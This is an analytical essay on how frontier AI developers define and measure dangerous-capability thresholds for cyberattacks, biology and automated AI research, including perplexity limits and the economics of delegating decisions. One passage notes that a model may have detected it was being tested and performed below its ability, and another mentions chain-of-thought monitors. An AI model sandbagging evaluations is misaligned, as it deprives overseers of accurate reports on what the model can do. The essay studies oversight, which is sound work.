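One of the three companies, Anthropic, has no threshold for cyberattacks. In May 2025 its policy mentioned models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, but described the exact threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". The February 2026 rewrite removed the category without defining either, and the July version does not restore it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but its policy does not commit it to adding safeguards at any particular level.

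Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only level describe roughly the same harm, a meaningful boost to large-scale attacks on defended targets. They think a common standard at that level is feasible. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would be expected to add compared with a world without generative AI. For example, a model that automatically finds and exploits serious flaws could count as High at OpenAI without yet reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, if good defences or limited access kept the expected harm low.

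OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies, and OpenAI has since begun to use it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. By 1 September, it had run more tests and decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI explained that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

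Google DeepMind might have judged that a comparable model crossed its single cyber threshold, but that threshold does not separate a model that makes human attackers much more effective from one that can attack well-defended systems by itself. Anthropic's policy would not have required it to determine whether the model had either capability. These differences affect developers' costs, because a developer whose model reaches the Critical level has to pay for stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

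OpenAI's Critical rating does not by itself determine who can use a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical in October and made it available to paying users. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, received the same rating in November, but CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company offered it only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Other developers could agree to recognise a Critical level and still disagree about how widely to release a model that reaches it.

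### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026, two rival developers had models that showed the same dangerous capability in a simulated attack on a corporate network, but only one of the developers had a cyber threshold in its framework. The simulation requires an AI agent to complete 32 steps, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used it to track successive models. Every run begins from the same point of entry, which makes the results easier to compare but leaves out some of the work of a real attack.

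GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps, with a tenth of the computing budget that later models had. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April, averaged 22, and each completed the whole attack in some runs, which no earlier model had done. Anterola and colleagues say that OpenAI and the institute each identified these first completions as a meaningful threshold.

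Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, citing OpenAI's system card. They report 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and note that an earlier report by the institute gave 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few for such differences to mean much. A model that finishes 2 runs in 10 could plausibly have a true completion rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and one that finishes 6 in 10 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. If one tester counted two completions for a model and another counted three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Results are also comparable only if testers use the same computing budget, because models do better when they can work for longer, and the researchers found no point at which the improvement stopped.

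OpenAI's written framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches its High level, which includes automating cyber operations from end to end "against reasonably hardened targets". To apply this rule to its result, OpenAI still had to judge whether a simulated network was hardened enough to count, since success there does not directly measure success against a real company.

Anthropic's model had more completions, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to compare it with. It could still restrict the model. On 2 April Anthropic (2026) had amended its policy to make clear that it was free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, even if the policy did not require them. It also had classifiers, access controls and monitoring for biological and chemical risks, which it could adapt for cyber misuse. Mythos Preview could therefore have safeguards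 without a cyber threshold, but outsiders had no earlier promise to judge them against, and Anthropic could later relax them without breaching such a threshold.

### Automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's experience suggests that agreeing on wording would not be enough. In February 2026, under its older policy, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It decided the model could not, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a rewritten policy that replaced the threshold with one based on the pace of progress.

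A model, or a group of models, can now cross the threshold in two ways. The first is that models might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at double the normal rate, which it defines as two years' progress in one, and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year brought improvements equivalent to training with nine times as much computing power, a year at double the rate would bring the equivalent of 81 times as much, because the gains multiply.

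Anthropic has clarified this definition twice. In April it explained that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July it considered a case in which AI does much of the research but progress is no faster than before because of some other constraint, such as a slowdown in computing power. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since progress might stay steady instead of accelerating out of control. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

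An outside review then showed that there was still room to disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unpublished version of its August risk report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

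METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but said this figure was uncertain. The estimated speedup depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and of the earlier period used for comparison. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

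Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing to American financial regulators, in which Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a system card saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the progress that Anthropic expects from its research. Another developer whose threshold had the same wording could reasonably wait until it had observed the acceleration in its own models, and would declare the threshold crossed months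 later.

Developers also differ in what they commit to do when they reach a threshold. OpenAI must pause development at its Critical level. If Anthropic reaches its own threshold for AI research, it plans to undertake ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and produce risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It has not promised unconditionally to stop, because its firmest commitments to delay a model depend on what its rivals are doing. The two companies could therefore adopt the same definition of dangerously fast AI research, agree that both had reached it, and still disagree about whether either had to stop.

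## How a common threshold could be measured

Developers that agree on the wording of a threshold still need a common way to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard and a shared measuring procedure, so that an outsider could check every company's models in the same way. For cyberattacks, they estimate harm in dollars and propose a test that would trigger safeguards. For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number. For automated AI research, they measure how fast models are improving. OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed a more basic measure, how well a model predicts text.

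### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues begin with expected harm, the average damage per year that people would do with a model's help. They calculate it in four steps:

1. For each type of attack, multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm of a success.
2. Do the same for a world without AI, and subtract the result.
3. Add up the differences for all types of attack.
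4. Multiply the total by a number for the release condition, which is the way the company makes the model available. Public access through the developer's interface counts as 1. Downloadable weights count as more, and access for vetted users counts as less.

In symbols, the added harm is

*s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the probability of success, *h* the harm per success and *s* the number for the release condition. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it, and Σ means adding up all the types of attack.

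The probability of success can itself be a product, because many attacks fail unless every phase works. For an attack that takes over a company's network, the researchers list seven uncertain phases, such as getting in and moving from one machine to another, with success rates between 50% and 90%. The product of these rates is about 8%. The researchers put the chance of successfully moving between machines at 65%. A model that raised this to 100% would increase the whole attack's chance of success to only about 13%.

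With a common unit, outsiders can compare OpenAI's capability-based cyber thresholds with Google DeepMind's harm-based one. Companies using the method must also state how they will release the model, because a model too dangerous to publish for download might be acceptable if only a few vetted users have access.

### The cyber example

Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year worldwide, based on earlier research that gave a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack. Phishing for passwords, for example, accounts for $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each.

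They then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. For phishing, they assume 16 million more attempts, a 20% increase, of which 12% succeed. That adds $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 more attempts and $4 million per success. They set the success rate at 60% because the model completed six of ten simulated network attacks. These ransomware attacks add $12 billion. All ten types together add $67.9 billion a year.

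These figures include only new attempts and exclude any increase in existing criminals' success. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add another $16 billion.

The researchers compare the total, $67.9 billion, with a limit of $1 billion. To meet that limit, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. The table shows the researchers' estimates of exposure under five release conditions, with a range where exposure depends on the attacker's skill.

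| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

On these assumptions, safety filters remove about 42% of the harm, but the developer needs to remove 98.5%. Vetting users removes much more because it keeps out nearly all low-skilled criminals, who cause most of the estimated damage. State hackers can pose as legitimate customers, so 9% of the exposure from them remains.

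Apart from the worldwide total, almost all of these inputs are the researchers' illustrative estimates. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and no measurements support the exposure figures. If vetting were about three times less effective than they assume, a release to vetted users would also exceed $1 billion. The 1.5% target also depends on the worldwide total, and would be about 7% if cybercrime cost $100 billion a year and about 0.7% if it cost $1 trillion. An auditor would need evidence on how often vetting admits the wrong people, how often users get around the filters, and how well the company protects accounts and weights from theft.

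Anterola and colleagues also set the defensive benefits of AI to zero, although a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. This matters most for phishing, fraud and common malware, which make up about 73% of the total. The researchers judge that defenders already use AI to fight these attacks. If better defences cancelled half of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, so public access would still far exceed the limit.

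The researchers took their $1 billion limit from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which applies that figure to damage from a single incident. Their own total covers a whole year and consists mostly of small crimes, including almost two million successful phishing attacks, so the two are only loosely comparable. They say they use the legal figure only to indicate a rough scale. A government could reasonably tolerate $1 billion of scattered fraud but not a single billion-dollar attack on a power grid, even though both would add the same amount to a yearly total.

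The estimate is also a poor guide to where to set a capability threshold. If the model had failed all ten simulated attacks, with everything else unchanged, the total would still have been about $49.9 billion. The researchers also have two estimates of the chance of taking over a company's network, 60% from the simulation and 8% from multiplying the phases. Using 8% for the two types of attack on large companies would lower the total to about $52 billion. All these totals are roughly fifty times the limit or more, so the calculation is more useful for deciding how to release a model than for deciding which test result should trigger safeguards.

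### A trigger based on test runs

Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network at a rate "distinguishable from zero". They prefer this trigger because they think companies would find it harder to dispute a line between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding than a line at, say, 5%, where somebody would have to justify the number.

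This would be the lowest of several thresholds. Higher ones would cover finding flaws in real software and breaking into well-defended targets without human help. The researchers say the current policy question already concerns these higher thresholds, because one automated system had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software by the time they wrote.

To decide whether a completion rate is distinguishable from zero, they use a Clopper–Pearson interval. This is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. At the usual 95% level, the lower end is the rate at which a model would do at least as well as it did in only 2.5% of tests. For one completion in ten runs, the lower end *p* satisfies

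1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent. The proposed rule requires safeguards if the lower end is above zero.

The rule amounts to "at least one completion", because the lower end of the interval is above zero after any completion and exactly zero after none, however many runs the tester makes. The decision therefore still depends on a single noisy result, which the researchers added the interval to prevent.

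A single completion is good evidence that a model can carry out the attack. The bigger danger is missing a capable model because it fails every run by chance, and the table shows how often this would happen.

| True completion rate | No completions in 10 runs | No completions in 30 runs | No completions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
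| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail every run of a ten-run test about 35% of the time, yet it would still be useful to an attacker who could try repeatedly. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, so they cannot by themselves justify the researchers' entry of "< 0.05" for two models that failed all ten runs.

Developers must therefore agree on the number of runs before anyone starts testing. Otherwise, one developer could stop after five failures while another, with an equally capable model, kept going until it saw a success. A developer could also run several batches and report only the one with the fewest successes. If a model's true success rate is 10%, the chance that at least one of three ten-run batches contains no successes is about 72%.

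The computing budget matters for the same reason. In the institute's tests, increasing the amount of text a model could process and produce from 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. A model that never finishes a task with 100 million tokens might finish it with a billion. Anterola and colleagues would fix both the budget, at 100 million tokens, and the software that connects the model to its tools, but the results still wouldn't show what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

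A stricter rule could put the burden of proof on the developer, which would avoid the extra safeguards only if the upper end of the interval was below an agreed rate. For a rate of 5%, the developer would need 72 runs without a completion. That would be more expensive than ten runs, and the companies would have to agree on the 5%, but a developer could no longer pass by testing very little.

### Why biology has no number

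The same formula could in principle apply to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues do not estimate its three quantities for this case because nobody has observed any of them. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so there is no success rate to measure, and any casualty figure would be hypothetical. Researchers can correct a bad estimate of phishing losses when new crime data arrive, but they would have no data for checking an estimate of harm from biological attacks.

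The probability of success is hard to estimate even in theory. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. AI helps most with planning, but people who are already good at planning gain little from it. If they already get through that stage 80% of the time, perfect planning advice would raise the attack's overall chance of success by at most a quarter. The later stages depend on materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

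This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers give two reasons not to rely on it. First, some stages have several possible routes, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. Second, AI design tools and laboratory robots are starting to help with practical work, so today's barriers may weaken.

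A common trigger would also need a test that is hard enough that models do not already score near the maximum, that several companies accept, and that covers an attack from start to finish. The researchers found no biology test that met all three criteria. On a virology troubleshooting test, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the process. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process, because they compare the plans people write with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so these differences may be noise. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and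 performed below its ability.

Anterola and colleagues describe the trigger they would want. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. The trigger might apply if the chance of a successful attack doubled in at least a tenth of the simulations, provided the improvement came from the stages that are hardest now. The expert estimates do not exist yet. Estimating expected deaths would also require the starting probability, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance.

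### The rate of AI progress

Automated AI research has no list of attacks to count, so Anterola and colleagues looked for a level that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted. They propose that a model crosses the common threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

The figures come from OpenAI's framework, which refers to producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up "for several months". Anthropic's policy refers to double the normal rate over a year. The researchers show that the two can produce the same amount of extra progress. A year at double speed brings 24 months' worth of normal progress, and three months at five times normal speed bring 15, so each adds 12 months. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either.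 The researchers chose the five-times version because it takes more advanced AI to reach, which makes it the least demanding rule for developers.

The two rules are equivalent only at those exact speeds. A developer that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times the gain in either rule, but would never cross the common threshold. The 1.9-fold speedup that METR estimated for Anthropic's models would not have crossed it either, although Anthropic declared its own threshold met.

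Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They subtract the score of a company's earlier model from that of its latest one and divide the difference by the time between the two releases, which must be at least three months. They compare this rate with a baseline from a fixed period. If the baseline moved forward each year, a steady acceleration could raise it so gradually that no model ever appeared to break the trend.

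They compared Anthropic's score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview with the 145 of Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which gives a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was 16.4 points a year, from the gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's models had improved about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

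The calculation is easy to check, but a developer can influence some of its inputs. Delaying a release makes progress look slower, so outsiders would ideally use the date a model became available inside the company. The scores for Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's public one. A rule that applied to several companies would require someone to run the same benchmarks on all their models.

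Even a correct measurement doesn't show why progress sped up. A company might have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether AI has also improved unusually fast at research tasks, but they add that rapid progress might justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. The measure also lags. A new model's score reflects the help that earlier models gave in creating it, so any acceleration the new model causes will appear only in its successors' scores.

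### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before, and a developer can measure it before it has a finished product. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and later train it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

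Suppose a model predicts two tokens, and gives the correct one a probability of 50% the first time and 12.5% the second. Multiplying these gives 6.25%. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root to get their average (the geometric mean), which is 25%. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, so it is 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which here is about 1.39. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

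OpenAI published its own models' scores with the proposal. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began answering mathematical questions that had been open for years. Improving from 0.99 to 0.76 is like choosing among about 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

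That uncertainty is the main argument for using perplexity. A test for biological or cyber abilities can find only what its designers thought to look for, while a limit on perplexity would stop developers before they reached the next set of unexpected abilities. He thinks AI could produce a wave of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up.

Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to go below an agreed score, judged alongside other measurements, "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, they could go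 on to the next limit, which would have its own condition.

OpenAI's chief scientist did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also does not define the milestone for lifting the limit, explain how to measure it or name anyone to verify it. Two companies could sign the same limit and later disagree about whether a new monitoring tool was good enough to lift it.

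Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Reactions from outside the company, many of which appear in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), were often more positive about the disclosure than about the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity a natural quantity to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another person at METR, who posts as Tenobrus, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to training compute, because developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That is a reason for caution about moving to lower scores, but it also means nobody has a good basis for choosing where to set the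 limit.

The Vanguard USA found no report in the first coverage of another developer agreeing to the proposal. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative.

### Comparing perplexity across companies

Companies cannot yet compare their scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Microsoft's AI chief. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki making a similar point, though he believes developers could find a way to compare them if they were more open with one another.

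Part of the problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage of 1,000 characters, so that each model's logarithms add up to 200. One company splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its model scores 0.8 per token, while the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its model scores 1.0. That difference is slightly larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and the models in which OpenAI saw major new abilities. OpenAI changed its token system with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the company's published scores may not correct for this.

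This is easy to fix. If both companies divide by the number of characters, both get 0.2.

Differences in data are harder to deal with. OpenAI's scores come from a sample of its own internal code that it kept out of training. A rival's model might do worse on this sample because it had seen less code in OpenAI's style. The companies would need a common set of texts that none could train on, since a model that had memorised it would score far too well. The set would also have to be large enough to give stable results. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its sample is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement.

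Companies normally want good scores, but a company near an agreed limit would want a bad one so that it could continue development. It could train on less of the kind of text used in the test, or submit a version of the model that scores worse. An outside tester with its own secret texts on many subjects would make this harder.

### What perplexity leaves out

A good perplexity score doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the score also depends on how confident the model is. On a test where every question has two possible answers, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time will always prefer the right answer, and its score is 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 30% on the tenth is wrong a tenth of the time, but its score is about 0.13, which is much better because lower scores are better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell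 Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models in this way. So it is risky to treat a small difference between two companies' scores as a difference in ability.

A larger gap is that perplexity misses gains from training after pretraining. Models became much more capable when developers taught them to reason step by step, and Pachocki acknowledges that this does not lower perplexity. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. He also reads GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as having similar scores. On that reading, a limit set just below GPT-4.5's score would have let OpenAI develop GPT-5.5, its first model to complete the simulated network attack.

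The lowest possible score is also unknown. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach 0. Mint quotes Pachocki as expecting smaller improvements to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach the minimum. If the minimum were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove about a sixth. Developers choosing a series of limits would therefore not know how far apart to set them.

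Perplexity could still give an early warning that a new base model, the product of pretraining, is much stronger than the last. But developers would also have to test the finished model, after it has learned to reason and use tools, and agree on a result at which to stop. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for such tests.

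## Which decisions are left to each member

Even a test that every developer accepted would settle only part of what happens to a dangerous model. Between agreeing to have a threshold and restricting a model, somebody has to take five decisions:

1. where the threshold lies
2. which test to use
3. whether a particular model has crossed the threshold
4. which safeguards follow
5. who checks all this

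For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose the tests, decided whether the model met the threshold and selected the safeguards, although it invited outsiders such as SecureBio to contribute evidence.

A group can make some of these decisions jointly and leave the rest to each member, but a member's own decisions can undermine the joint ones. For example, members might agree to restrict any model that helps novices make pathogens. One member could then choose a test too crude to detect such help, or detect it and add a filter that users can easily bypass.

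### Who decides under each agreement

| Agreement | Where the threshold lies | Which test | Whether a model has crossed it | Which safeguards follow | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company decides how far to involve outsiders |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Member, with a suggested core threshold for biology | Member, with advice to combine kinds of evidence | Member | Member | Member decides how far to involve outsiders |
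| White House Accord | Company | Company | Company | Company | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Company, in a form the Code prescribes | Company, within general requirements | Company | Company, within general requirements | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company describes its use of outsiders, and the state can enforce |
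| Standards Authority (planned) | Authority, for which models need evaluation | Authority | Undecided | Undecided | Authority or auditors it accredits |

Under every agreement now in force, each developer judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold. The agreements differ mainly in what the developer must write down and who gets to examine it. The public may learn little even from an outside audit. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the White House Accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

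The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more demanding. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each of these, the signatory defines its own risk tiers, which are similar to thresholds. It must base them on what a model can do, but may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory also writes its own acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether the risk at a given tier is acceptable, and includes a safety margin for error. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

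The Code therefore specifies which dangers need thresholds and what form a threshold must take, while each company chooses how high to set it. A developer whose policy has no cyber threshold must still define a cyber tier under the Code, but can set it at any level it can justify. Developers must send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must also have qualified outsiders test each model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or an early search for evaluators fails.

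California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow its own framework, which must include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, as Anterola and colleagues note. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts much higher, at thousands of casualties. But under the law, the developer still decides which capability creates such a risk. The law also gives companies some reason to promise less, because a company could break it by failing to meet a strict, precise threshold it had written down, while a vague threshold would leave more room to argue that it had complied.

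OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules. Its risk assessment applies to models OpenAI has released and to some internal use where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

Demis Hassabis's original proposal for a standards body would have left developers fewer decisions. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. A board with a majority of independent experts would oversee the tests. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, so the body would have decided whether the release could go ahead. Dario Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, which would have given the government that decision.

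### Why leave decisions to members at all

Developers know their own models best, because they have seen how each model behaved throughout training and know which tools and safeguards they can attach to it. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* makes the related point that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete as the technology changes.

The right test can also depend on how a company releases its model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained versions of them to be as harmful as possible, because anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same. A company offering a model only through a monitored interface would need that test less. The Frontier Model Forum still thinks outsiders can be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas, where the developer may lack data or expertise.

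The main argument against delegation is that members gain from lenient assessments. A company that finds its model below a threshold can release it sooner and spend less on safeguards, while much of the harm from a wrong assessment would fall on other people. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to check the results. A company can then justify a fast release while claiming to keep commitments similar to its competitors', which pressures the competitors to loosen their own rules.

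The gpt-oss tests show how much an outside reviewer can depend on the company. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and recommended that the company give clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. Before publishing, METR had to remove a comparison between a draft and the final version of OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The comparison was relevant to how OpenAI had followed up the recommendation. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions.

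### How much discretion is worth allowing

Economists have studied this trade-off as a problem of delegation, in which one party has the authority to decide but another knows more and wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) analyses the case where the party in charge cannot pay the other for a good decision and can only limit the options it chooses from. With safety thresholds, the group sets the limits and each member chooses a threshold within them.

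Suppose a threshold can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, where higher numbers are laxer because they let a model become more capable before safeguards apply. The right threshold depends on technical facts and is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The member knows the right threshold but wants one 2 points laxer. The group knows only that the member leans this way. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so being wrong by 2 points gives a loss of 4.

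If the group fixes the threshold at 5 for every case, the average loss is 8.33. The member can't use anything it knows, and the threshold can be wrong by as much as 5 points.

If the group lets the member choose freely, the threshold is always 2 points too lax, for a loss of 4. The group still gains more from the member's knowledge than it loses from the member's bias.

The group can do better still by letting the member choose any threshold up to 8. When the right threshold is below 6, which happens 60% of the time, the member goes 2 points too high as before, at a cost of 4. When it is above 6, the member would like to go past 8 but can't. The threshold is then 8, never more than 2 points wrong, and the average cost in these cases is 1.33. Altogether the average is

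0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.33 = 2.93

A cap of 8 is best because, when it stops the member, the right threshold lies between 6 and 10 and averages 8. The same reasoning gives the best cap for other biases.

| Points by which the member wants to be too lax | Average cost with full discretion | Best cap | Average cost with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 5.40 |
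| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7.47 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 8.33 |

With a bias of 3, full discretion is already worse than the fixed rule. With a bias of 5, the best cap is 5. The member never wants a threshold below 5 and may not go above it, so it always picks 5, and capped discretion gives the same result as the fixed rule.

A common floor is this kind of cap, because it limits only how lax a member may be. In the example with a bias of 2, members would use their own judgement in 60% of cases and follow the floor in the rest.

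Members of a group share one floor but may be biased to different degrees. If every member wants to be 2 points too lax, the best floor is at 8. If half want exactly the right threshold and half want to be 4 points too lax, the average bias is still 2, but the best common floor is stricter, at about 7.2, and the average loss rises from 2.93 to about 4.36. Losses grow disproportionately with the size of a mistake, so the best floor depends most on the laxest members. That floor sometimes forces careful members to be stricter than the facts require. Wider differences between members therefore justify less discretion, even if the group is no laxer on average.

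Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for discretion. If the right threshold could lie anywhere from 0 to 20, a member with a bias of 5 should have some discretion. A fixed rule at 10 would produce an average loss of 33.3, and a cap of 15 would halve that loss.

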